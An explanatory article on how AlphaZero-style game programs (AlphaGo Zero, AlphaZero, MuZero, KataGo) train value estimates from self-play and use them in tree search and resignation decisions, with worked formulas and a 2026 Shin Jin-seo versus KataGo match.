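# How AlphaZero-style game agents use their own value estimates to search and to resign

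## The agents and what they predict about their games

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo are programs that learn board games by playing against themselves. Each has a neural network that takes a position and outputs, among other things, a forecast of how the game will end. The program uses this forecast to choose its moves, and AlphaGo Zero also uses it to decide when to resign. Because the same program plays both sides of its training games, the forecast is about its own future results.

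### The games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19, and remove enemy stones they completely surround. The game ends when both players pass. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes scoring in which a player gets one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the higher total wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi, typically 7.5. The half point rules out ties. A win counts the same whatever the margin.

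When one player is much stronger, the weaker one can take a handicap by playing Black and starting with two or more stones already on the board. 羊城晚报's match report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) estimates that two stones are worth about 17 points.

A chess player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot parry. Many games between strong players end in draws. Shogi, or Japanese chess, uses a larger board, and players can return pieces they capture to the board as their own.

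In all these games a player may resign, which means conceding before the end and taking an ordinary loss. People resign out of courtesy and to save time. A program that plays millions of training games has more time to save, but it may give up games it would have won. AlphaGo Zero's developers measured this risk by making the program play some games to the end without resigning.

### Four systems

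In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. It had learned in part from the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned entirely from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

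In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They applied AlphaGo Zero's method, nearly unchanged, to chess and shogi as well as Go, training a separate copy for each game. AlphaGo Zero predicted its probability of winning, but because chess games can be drawn, AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

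Both of those programs use the exact rules of the game to work out which position a sequence of moves leads to. MuZero has to learn a substitute for those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with three parts. The first turns the observed board into a set of internal numbers. The second takes those numbers and a candidate move, and computes the numbers for the next step. The third computes forecasts from the numbers. The internal numbers don't have to correspond to any board, legal or not, as long as the forecasts are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, and the same algorithm set a new record across 57 Atari games.

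KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, follows the AlphaZero method but trains with far less computation. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of the method, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Besides the winner, its network predicts the final point difference and which player will hold each point of the board. Anyone can download the code and the trained networks, so outsiders can check the forecasts. KataGo's *Releases* (2026) include a new version from May 2026, and that summer the project released networks based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the new networks misread complicated fights less often.

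### Policy, value estimate and search

One of the network's two main outputs in each of these programs is the policy, which gives a probability for each legal move in a position before the program looks ahead. On a full-sized Go board, the policy has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 intersections and one for passing.

The value estimate, written v, is a single number for the side to move. It runs from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. To read it as an expected score, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, add one and halve the result:

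expected score = (v + 1) / 2

A value of 0 is therefore an expected score of 50%, a value of +0.6 is 80%, and a value of −0.9 is 5%. Go with a fractional komi has no draws, so 5% means winning one game in twenty. Chess allows draws, so 5% could mean five wins and no draws in a hundred games, or ten draws and no wins. A value of 0 could describe a dead draw or a wild position that either side may win. KataGo's network outputs the probabilities of a win and a loss separately, and v is the first minus the second.

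A single evaluation by the network is quick but rather rough, so the programs look ahead before they move, using Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. The network evaluates each new position, and for each move the search averages the value estimates of the positions it has explored after that move. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 passes through the tree, called visits, for every move, which took about 0.4 seconds per move. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves. AlphaGo Zero dropped those playouts and uses the network alone to evaluate positions.

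The root value is the search's average value for the current position on the board. The program therefore has two forecasts for every position it faces, the network's immediate value estimate and the root value after search. These can differ, for example when the root value reflects a trap six moves deep that the network's estimate may not account for.

### Strength and accuracy

The usual measure of strength is Elo, a rating scale on which the gap between two players translates into an expected score. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Silver and colleagues rated a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, at 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, a sibling program that had begun with human games, at 4,858. The gap of 327 points implies an expected score of about 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a separate 100-game match between the two. The prediction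 was close even though the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours a side.

A very strong program could still be badly overconfident, because Elo measures how often it wins and not whether its forecasts are right. Forecasts are better judged by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. One test is to collect many positions in which v is close to −0.9 and play them out. If the program is well calibrated, the side to move will score about 5%.

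Besides being calibrated, a useful forecast has to separate the positions that lead to wins from the ones that lead to losses. A Go program that output 0 for every position would be almost perfectly calibrated, since the side to move wins about half the time across all positions, but its forecasts would be useless for choosing a move or deciding when to resign.

### What a value estimate means

These programs learn through self-play, in which the same agent plays both sides and then trains on the games. For each position in a finished game, training moves the value estimate toward the result that the side to move actually got. No human expert or outside program evaluates the position. The value estimate is therefore a forecast of the result if the same agent, using search, played both sides from that position.

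When Go programs' win percentages became widely available, players argued over whether they were real win rates. In a 2018 forum thread, *On the accuracy of winrates*, Spight denied that they were win rates of anything known. Spight wrote that a 60% estimate for White does not mean White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games played from that position. Another contributor, dfan, replied that AlphaGo Zero's number is supposed to be that kind of fraction, with AlphaGo Zero playing both sides. If the side to move wins two-thirds of the games from a certain kind of position, training pulls the estimate toward a win two-thirds of the time and toward a loss the rest of the time, so it settles at around two-thirds. Spight called this a plausible theory that still needed testing.

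Both had a point. Training does aim at a frequency, but across a class of similar positions rather than across repeated games from a single one. The program almost never meets the same position twice except near the start of the game, and it plays with little randomness after the opening. A third contributor, moha, pointed out that if it did replay one middle-game position many times, it would probably get nearly the same result each time, so the true figure for that position would be close to 0% or 100%. The 60% describes all the positions that the network treats as similar to this one. Its accuracy is an empirical question, as Spight said, and a network can treat two positions as alike when one misplaced stone makes them quite different.

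The value estimate is a forecast of the agent's own games, not the result of perfect play. Go and chess involve no luck or hidden information, so perfect play by both sides from a given position always leads to the same result. A perfect player's forecast for Go would therefore always be 0% or 100%, as the contributor jlt noted in the same thread; in chess it could also be a certain draw. Values in between reflect the agent's limits. Some of the uncertainty is ordinary, because a long game leaves room for many more mistakes. Some comes from failing to work out what is already on the board, such as which of two groups of stones will capture the other. The dfan posts distinguish these two reasons for a value of 50%, but v alone doesn't show which one applies. Two versions of a program can also give the same position different values and both be right, because each value is a forecast of that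 version's own games.

The estimate can also be very different from the chance of beating some other opponent, as a match in Seoul in July 2026 shows. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, with a two-stone handicap in each. At the start of the deciding game, Shin was 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report that does not name the program behind the figures. A 99% chance makes sense if both players are equally strong, but it was far above Shin's real chance against KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organizers chose the handicap and a time advantage to make the match roughly even, giving Shin five hours per game and KataGo 20 seconds per move.

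Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The third game took 221 moves, according to 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. Three games are a small sample, but a player with a true 99% chance of winning each game would lose at least one in only about 3% of such matches. The longer record points the same way. 观察者网, citing the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, reports that KataGo had won overwhelmingly when giving professionals two stones. Those professionals also started from positions that a strong program would evaluate as nearly won.

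For KataGo, the same figure is an expected score of 1%, or v = −0.98. A program set to resign at −0.9 would have given up the first game before playing a stone, but KataGo won that game. The forecast could still have been right about self-play, but resigning would have been a mistake because KataGo was playing someone other than itself.

These agents forecast the results of their own games and use the forecasts to choose moves and, in some cases, to decide when to resign. How good are the forecasts? Does making and using them amount to self-evaluation, or does the agent evaluate only the board?

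## Training a network to predict its own results

AlphaGo Zero's network starts with random weights, so its first forecasts are useless. They improve as the program repeatedly plays games, labels the positions with the results, and adjusts the network to fit those results.

### From games to training data

The strongest version so far plays the training games, in batches of 25,000. It searches before every move, and the moves' shares of the search visits form a set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games differ. After that it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search may try any legal move.

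After the game, the program labels every position with z, which is +1 if the side to move won and −1 if it lost. If Black won, positions with Black to move get +1 and positions with White to move get −1. If a side resigns a game it would not have lost, every position in that game gets the wrong label.

Training runs alongside play. Each training step draws 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and changes the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors on them. After every 1,000 steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network and generates the next training games.

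The forecasts therefore lag a little behind the agent. The latest 500,000 games make up 20 batches, and weaker versions of the agent may have played many of them. The games also contain the random opening moves and the noise. This means v forecasts results between recent, slightly erratic versions.

### The loss function

A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets, and training tries to make it as small as possible. For a single position, Silver and colleagues use

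l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where p is the policy, θ stands for all the network's weights and c is a constant.

The value term, (z − v)², is the squared error of the forecast. If v is +0.6 and the side to move wins, the term is 0.16. If that side loses, it is 2.56. Now suppose that the side to move wins a fraction q of the games that pass through positions of a certain kind. The average value term for those positions is

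q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)(1 + v)²

which is smallest when v = 2q − 1. Converted to an expected score, that is exactly q, the frequency of winning.

The policy term, −π·log p, is short for −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the legal moves a. It is smallest when the policy equals the search probabilities. If the search gave two moves 80% and 20% of the visits, the loss is 0.69 for a policy of 50% each and falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the policy is also 80% and 20%. The network thus learns to immediately propose moves that it previously needed a search to find, so the next search starts from better proposals.

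The last term is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by c, which is 0.0001. It keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its training data.

The value and policy terms count equally, and one network produces both outputs from mostly the same layers. Silver and colleagues tested whether this sharing helps by training separate and combined networks on the same self-play games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves, but it had a lower value error and made the program about 600 Elo points stronger. Part of the gain came from faster computation, but Silver and colleagues give more credit to the shared layers, which have to represent the board in a way that works for both outputs.

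### One result per game

A 200-move game provides 200 searches for the policy to learn from, but the value estimate gets what Wu calls "only one noisy binary result per entire game". In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero trained on about 1.4 billion positions sampled from 4.9 million games, so it used each result almost 300 times on average. It also trained on rotated and reflected boards, since the rules of Go are the same in every orientation, but these extra boards add no new results.

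The results are noisy labels because they depend on everything that happens later in the game. Suppose Black plays well for 180 moves, reaches a winning position, then blunders and loses. All of Black's positions get the label −1, including those in which Black was far ahead. Black wins most games from similar positions, so the noise averages out, but only over many games.

Using one result so many times can also lead a large network to memorize individual games and their winners, because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and have the same eventual winner. This happened to an earlier 12-layer network trained on human games from the KGS Go server. Its squared error, divided by four to give a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Always predicting an even game (v = 0) would give an error of 0.25, which is lower than the network's error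 on new games.

### Outcome error on professional games

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's forecasts on games between human professionals. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. They give the sizes of this network and AlphaGo Zero's networks in blocks, which are small groups of layers.

| Network | KGS games used in training | Other KGS games | Professional games |
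|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, trained on human games | 0.19 | 0.37 | – |
| 20 blocks, trained on human games | 0.177 | 0.185 | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | – | – | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | – | – | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, yet it predicted the winners of professional games better than a network trained on them. It was worse at predicting the professionals' moves. Its 20-block version got 49.0% right, against 54.3% for the human-trained network. In an author's copy of the paper, Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting outcomes. That looks like a slip, since the same sentence in the *Nature* version is about moves, which agrees with the figures.

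A well-calibrated forecaster would have an error of 0.177 if it gave the favorite a 77% chance in every position, and about 0.207 if it always gave it 71%. No forecaster could get close to zero, because professional games usually start out roughly even.

The networks in this comparison differed in more than whether they trained on self-play or human games. The KGS games came from amateurs, and Silver and colleagues gave the value term only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on them, to prevent memorization. The test also used other players' games, so it shows that the forecasts carry over to human play but doesn't measure how well AlphaGo Zero predicts its own results. The 40-block network was much stronger than the 20-block one but did slightly worse on the test, perhaps because its own games were less like human ones. The gap of 0.003 could also be chance.

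### Wins, draws and losses

In chess, AlphaZero labels a drawn game z = 0 and otherwise trains its value estimate in the same way. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method, can distinguish likely draws from balanced positions that either side could win, because it outputs separate probabilities for a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L). A function called softmax converts the network's three raw outputs into positive fractions that add up to one. The value estimate is W − L, so it is 0 both for a position with W = 2%, D = 96% and L = 2% and for one with W = 45%, D = 10% and L = 45%.

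The usual loss for such an output is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual result. If the game is drawn, the loss is 0.04 for the quiet position and 2.3 for the sharp one. If White wins, the loss is lower for the sharp position. Training therefore teaches the network to distinguish the two kinds of position, whereas with squared error the best output for both is v = 0.

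KataGo predicts a third outcome besides a win or a loss, "no result", which some rule sets prescribe when positions repeat in a long cycle.

### Learning from the score and the territory

The result of a Go game is one bit of information about who won, but the final board also shows who owns each of up to 361 points. Wu used this ownership data to train KataGo to predict the territory and the final margin.

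The ownership prediction gives, for every point, the probability that each player will hold it at the end. Its loss is

−w Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

summed over every point l and both players p. Here o is 1 if the player ended up with the point, 0 if not and ½ if the players share it, and ô is the network's forecast. The weight w is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board, so the whole map of the board counts about as much as the game result, which also has a weight of 1.5.

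The score prediction is a probability for every possible final margin, and it has two losses. One is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual margin. On its own, this loss would be no lower for a near miss than for a distant one. The other compares the forecast probability of finishing below each margin with whether the game did finish below it, and adds up the squared differences. If the true margin is 3.5 points, this sum is 2 when the network puts all its probability on 5.5 and 37 when it puts it all on 40.5. Both losses have a small weight, 0.02.

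According to Wu, this helps because ownership labels locate the network's mistakes. Suppose KataGo loses a game because it misjudged a group of stones in one corner as safe. Training on the result alone would take many games to isolate that mistake. With ownership labels, the error is large at the points in that corner and small elsewhere, so training changes the network's judgment of that corner. Wu suggests more generally that when an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, training a network to predict those events as well is likely to help.

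To test this, Wu ran an ablation, a training run with one component removed. After about two days of training, the full version of KataGo was rated 1,329 Elo and the version without score and ownership targets 1,139. The 190-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 75% for the full version. The reduced version needed about 1.65 times as much training as the full version to reach 1,139. This was the largest factor among the six components that Wu removed one at a time.

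The benefit lasted to the end of these runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional. But Wu's ratings measure playing strength rather than the accuracy of v, and some of the 190 points may have come from KataGo's use of its score forecasts when choosing moves. Wu cites more direct evidence from earlier work on another Go program, CGI, in which similar targets reduced the error in predicting the results of human games.

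Score and ownership labels exist only for finished games, so KataGo plays its training games to the end. This also avoids the wrong labels that mistaken resignations would produce.

### More results for the same computation

Another remedy for scarce results is to play more games. With a fixed amount of computation, a program can do this by searching less before each move, which would probably improve the value estimate even if the games got slightly worse. The original AlphaGo's value network learned from games that a policy network played against itself (Silver, 2016). Wu notes that those games were good enough to train a decent value network even though the program chose its moves without search.

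The policy needs longer searches than the value estimate does. It learns from the difference between its own move probabilities and those the search produces, and a short search rarely changes them much. Any fixed number of visits per move is therefore a compromise between training the policy and training the value estimate.

Wu's solution is playout cap randomization ("playout" is Wu's word for a visit). On a random quarter of the turns, KataGo runs a full search, at first of 600 visits. On all other turns it runs a fast search of 100 visits, without the exploratory noise, and just plays the move. Only the positions with a full search become training data. The average cost of a move is

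0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 visits

against 600 if every search were full. For the same computation, KataGo gets about 2.7 times as many games and results. It gives up some policy data in return, since it now records one position per 900 visits instead of one per 600. After two days of training, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200 visits, which leaves the trade-off much the same.

In the ablation runs, this method clearly beat fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 visits. Without it, the rating fell from 1,329 to 1,242, and the program needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same level. The run with 600 visits on every move had too few game results to learn from, and in an informal test its network overfitted badly until Wu doubled the number of recent positions it trained on.

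Starting games partway through also produces more independent results from the same number of moves, because each game ends sooner. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, introduced Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that saves positions from its games and searches, then starts many new games from them. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, Go-Exploit learned faster than standard AlphaZero and beat it in direct matches. It also trained on a wider variety of late positions and needed fewer random moves, so the improvement can't be due to the extra results alone.

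### Replacing the final result as the target

All of these methods keep the final result as the main target, but KataGo makes an exception in 2.5% of positions, where it tries an alternative move and searches the position that follows. That line usually has no final result, so KataGo uses the win rate estimated by the search as the label.

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, dropped final results almost entirely. Their program looks one move ahead, evaluates the position after each legal move and takes the best value as the target. Leaving aside a discount factor, the target for a position s is

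y(s) = max over moves a of −v(s after a)

The minus sign is needed because v is always the value for the side to move, and after a move that side is the opponent. If a move ends the game, the real result replaces the estimate. Accurate values therefore spread backward from finished positions, one move at a time.

This target doesn't depend on a blunder 50 moves later. But because the network learns from its own estimates, its errors could compound, and researchers have long known that this kind of training can become unstable. Boige and colleagues saw no such instability in 20 runs on Connect Four and 20 on Hex, a connection game, with a 7-by-7 board. They could compare every value with the true one because programs exist that play both games perfectly. The one-step method had a lower value error than AlphaZero in both games, even when AlphaZero used 512 visits per move.

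"True" here means the result of perfect play, whereas AlphaZero's network is trained to predict the results of the agent's own games. If a position is a theoretical win but the agent wins only 80% of its games from there and loses the rest, +0.6 is a perfect forecast of its results, yet this test counts it as an error of 0.4. The one-step target always uses the value of the best available move, so it trains the network toward the result of perfect play. This difference may explain part of AlphaZero's larger error.

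The new values did lead to better moves, though. When Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and policy but replaced its values with the one-step values, the program made fewer mistakes against a perfect opponent in both games. The same change strengthened MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero-style program, in Othello and 9-by-9 Go. Without a tree search, the one-step program lost to MiniZero in those larger games. Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-sized Go, where a correct value may have to spread back through hundreds of moves.

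## Directing the tree search with the value estimate

A game has too many continuations to evaluate them all, so the program uses the value estimates already collected in a search to choose which line to follow next.

### One visit from start to finish

For each move a in the search tree, the program stores three numbers. P(a) is the probability the policy assigned to the move. N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it. Q(a) is the average value over those visits, from the viewpoint of the player making the move.

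A visit begins at the current position on the board. The program follows the move with the highest PUCT score, does the same in the next position, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The score is

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

where N_total is the number of visits so far to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. Q(a) favors moves that have turned out well. The rest is an exploration bonus, which is largest for moves that have a high policy probability and few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere, so the search never rules out a move for good. A higher c means more exploration. Wu uses 1.1 for KataGo. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses 1.5 for an AlphaZero-style chess program that learned the game in 2.5 days on one machine with eight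 graphics processors.

When the visit reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree and the network evaluates it once. The policy supplies P for each move from that position, and the program includes the value estimate v in the averages. If the game is over in that position, the program uses the actual result instead of v. AlphaGo Zero also rotates or reflects the board at random before each evaluation, so that errors tied to one orientation tend to average out.

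The last step is the backup, in which the program retraces the path to the root. For every move on the path it raises N by one and updates the average:

new Q = (N · Q + v) / (N + 1)

Because v is the value for the side to move in the new position, the search flips its sign at every step back to the root. If the new position is worth +0.4 to White, who is to move, Black's move into that position gets −0.4, White's move before it gets +0.4, and so on. Both players in the tree therefore choose moves by the same rule, looking for a high value for their own side.

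Graphics processors work best on many positions at once, so Silver and colleagues evaluate them in batches of eight. While an evaluation is pending, the program temporarily counts that visit as a loss, which steers the other visits onto different paths. The program picks those paths before it has seen the pending results, which can weaken its play. In Braun's chess tests with 1,000 visits per move, following 16 paths at once made matches about eleven times faster and lowered the rating by 45 Elo, which was within the margin of error. With only 100 visits per move, the estimated drop was 235 Elo.

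### How one estimate redirects the search

Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1.5, and the search has made 100 visits so far.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Exploration bonus | PUCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.123 | 0.223 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.145 | 0.305 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.273 | 0.323 |

The bonus for C is 1.5 × 0.2 × √100 / 11 = 0.273. C has the lowest average and the lowest policy probability, but it has few visits, so the search explores it next.

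The visit follows C to a new position, which the network values at −0.35 from the viewpoint of the player choosing between A, B and C. This lowers C's average from 0.05 to (10 × 0.05 − 0.35) / 11 = 0.014. C's bonus also falls to 0.251 because C now has 11 visits. C's score is now 0.265, below B's 0.306, so the next visit goes to B. If the estimate had been +0.35, C would have an average of 0.077 and a score of 0.329, and the search would visit it again. C gets the next visit only if the estimate is above about +0.10.

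Each new estimate changes the average less as visits accumulate. Here the value of −0.35 lowered C's average by 0.036, but after 100 visits to C it would have lowered the same average by only 0.004.

A wrong estimate does the most damage early on, when it can stop the search from returning to a good move. Wu saw this in KataGo's training games. The random noise in the policy would lead the search to a good but unexpected move, the first evaluation would be negative, and the search would then neglect the move. Wu's remedy is to guarantee a minimum number of visits to every move from the root that has had at least one:

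minimum visits = √(2 · P(a) · N_total)

A move with a probability of 2% gets at least five visits in a 600-visit search. Most such moves are bad, so after the search KataGo subtracts the visits that PUCT alone would not have made. Otherwise the policy would learn to recommend moves that were visited only because of this minimum.

### Choosing the move

When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average. In the example it would play A, although B has the better average. A high average can come from only a few evaluations, but a move must keep a high PUCT score for a long time to collect many visits.

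If the three averages stayed as they were in the table, B would overtake A after 38 more visits, and the choice would change. A search therefore depends heavily on the policy when it is short and increasingly on the values as it gets longer. After each move, AlphaGo Zero starts its next search from the part of the tree below the move played, keeping the visits and averages already stored there.

Search adds a great deal of strength. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the policy's top move. A chess network that Braun tested reached 1,658 Elo without search, 2,456 with 100 visits per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Even after a fairly long search, more visits can change the choice of move. An earlier network's top choice after 600 visits matched its choice after 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions.

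### Moves without any visits

A move with no visits has no average value, so the program needs a substitute for Q, called first-play urgency. In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues set it to 0, the value of an even game.

Starting untried moves at a value of 0 makes the breadth of the search depend on who is ahead. For example, a search of a losing position might have made nine visits, all to a move with a policy probability of 0.64 and an average value of −0.6. With c at 1.1, that move scores −0.39. An untried move with a probability of just 1% scores +0.03, so the search tries it and many other unlikely moves before returning to the first. In a winning position, untried moves look worse than the ones already explored, so the search stays narrow.

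KataGo starts from the value of the position itself and subtracts a little:

Q of an untried move = V − 0.2 · √P_explored

Here V is the average value of the position and P_explored is the total policy probability of the moves already tried. In the losing position, an untried move gets a value of −0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.76 and a score of −0.73, so the search stays on the first move. The reduction grows as the search tries the moves with the highest policy probabilities, since the remaining moves are less likely to be good. KataGo drops the reduction at the root when it adds exploratory noise. Braun's program also starts untried moves at a reduced value of the parent position.

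### Why the root value differs from the first estimate

The root value averages all the evaluations in the tree. In the example, the 100 visits to A, B and C average 0.113. The network's first estimate for the root position can count as one more visit. If that estimate was 0.25, the root value is (100 × 0.113 + 0.25) / 101 = 0.114, so the first estimate barely changes the average.

Later evaluations come from positions further into the game, reached by moves that the search selected for both sides, so they can reflect replies that the first estimate missed. The root value also includes visits to weaker moves, which is why 0.113 is lower than B's average of 0.16. As a search continues, the best moves receive a growing share of the visits, and in theory the average approaches the result of perfect play. This average weights every evaluation equally, but KataGo can add a score term to the values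 and give less weight to evaluations with high predicted error.

The gap between the network's value estimate and the value after search shows which positions the network needs to evaluate better. Braun's program starts about half its training games from saved positions, and it is more likely to choose those where search substantially corrected the estimate.

### MuZero's three functions

MuZero's search uses the game's rules only to check which moves are legal in the current position. It relies on its learned model for everything beyond that position, including which moves are possible and when the game is over.

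Schrittwieser and colleagues write the three parts of the model as functions:

- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). This computes the internal numbers, called the hidden state, from the observations so far.
- Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). Besides the next hidden state, this predicts the immediate reward r for the move a.
- Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ). This computes the policy and value estimate from a hidden state.

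The superscript k counts imagined moves from the real position. For Go and shogi, h receives the last eight board positions. For chess, it receives the last 100, because some draws depend on how long the game has gone without progress or how often a position has occurred. For Atari games, it receives the last 32 screen images and the accompanying actions.

A visit in MuZero follows the same steps as before. At the end of the path, g computes a new hidden state and f evaluates it. The backup also adds any rewards predicted along the path, since an Atari player scores points during the game.

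To train the model, the program takes a position from a recorded game, computes its hidden state, and feeds in the next five moves the agent played. At each step, it compares the predicted policy with the share of search visits each move received at that point in the game, the predicted reward with the points scored, and the predicted value with a target z.

In board games, z is the final result, as in AlphaZero, and the training omits the reward prediction. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so there the target combines ten steps of real rewards with the agent's own forecast:

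z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ⁹u_{t+10} + γ¹⁰ν_{t+10}

u is a reward, ν is the root value that the search found ten steps later, and γ = 0.997 is a discount that makes later points count for less. A point about 231 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. Suppose the agent scores 10 points on the second of the ten steps and nothing on the others, and the later root value is 50. The target is 0.997 × 10 + 0.970 × 50 = 58.5, most of which comes from the agent's own estimate. Errors in that estimate can therefore enter the training data, whereas in board games the value target is always the actual result of the game.

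MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, repeats the searches from old games with the latest network. It uses the new visit shares for 80% of its policy updates and a recent network's estimate in the value target. This helps when data are scarce. With 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731% on a scale where 100% is human performance, compared with 431% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

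### Putting Q on a common scale

PUCT adds a value to a bonus, which works only if the two are of similar size. An Atari score in the thousands would swamp the bonus and stop exploration. MuZero therefore rescales the averages using the lowest and highest Q found in the tree so far:

rescaled Q = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

If the averages in the tree run from 900 to 1,000 points, a move at 950 is scaled to 0.5. The method can be used without knowing in advance how a game keeps score. It also magnifies small differences, including those due to error, when the averages are close together.

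In board games the limits of Q are known, and DeepMind's pseudocode for MuZero, which the GitHub user ipsec reposted as *MuZero pseudocode*, sets them to −1 and +1. The rescaled value is the expected score, (Q + 1) / 2. Rescaling halves the differences in value between moves but leaves the bonus unchanged. With c still at 1.5, the estimate of −0.35 in the example would no longer make the search choose B. C would score 0.758 and B 0.726, and even an estimate of −1 would leave C slightly ahead. A value of c is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of Q. MuZero's c rises with the length of the search, from 1.25 at the start to 1.29 after 800 visits and 1.95 after 20,000.

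The scale also changes the meaning of first-play urgency. The pseudocode gives untried moves a value of 0 after rescaling, which represents a certain loss rather than an even game. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), which covers a version for games with chance, keeps this rule. In backgammon, where a game can be worth up to three points, an untried move therefore starts at the equivalent of −3. According to a comment in both programs, fixed limits reproduce AlphaZero's behavior in board games, so AlphaZero may also have treated untried moves as losses.

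### Evaluating imagined positions

Beyond the root, MuZero evaluates hidden states that it has computed itself. Its value estimate for a position six moves ahead can be wrong because the prediction function f misjudges the hidden state, or because six applications of the dynamics function g have produced a hidden state that no longer corresponds to the real position.

The tree search can consider illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on the policy to avoid them, since it quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in the training games. The search can also continue past the end of the game. For this case, training treats the end as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same result.

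Neither the MuZero paper nor the pseudocode contains a resignation rule. In the pseudocode, a board game ends only when the rules end it or when it reaches the move limit, which is 722 in Go and 512 in chess and shogi. The program stores the root value after every move. A resignation rule would need this value, but in board games the program doesn't use it again. The pseudocode is simplified, so DeepMind's full training code could have had such a rule.

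### How accurate the learned model is

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero to play Go with searches of about 0.1 seconds and then allowed it up to 10 seconds per move. Although MuZero searches with a learned model, it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, which uses the real rules. In Atari games, longer searches helped less. Scores stopped improving at around 100 visits per move and fell slightly in much longer searches, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

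He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the errors by comparing the rewards that the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards that those actions earned. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. The errors were close to zero for one or two steps and grew with each further step, even for the agent's usual behavior. They were larger for actions that the agent rarely chose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better play that the same agent learned later.

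This limits what search can discover, because a model that undervalues an unfamiliar but good plan will steer the search away from it. To test the effect, He and colleagues replaced the policy in the search with equal probabilities for all actions. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than planning with the true rules. The policy in MuZero therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. The test was severe because it also replaced the value estimates at the ends of lines with random play inside the model. It did not include board games, where the only reward comes at the end.

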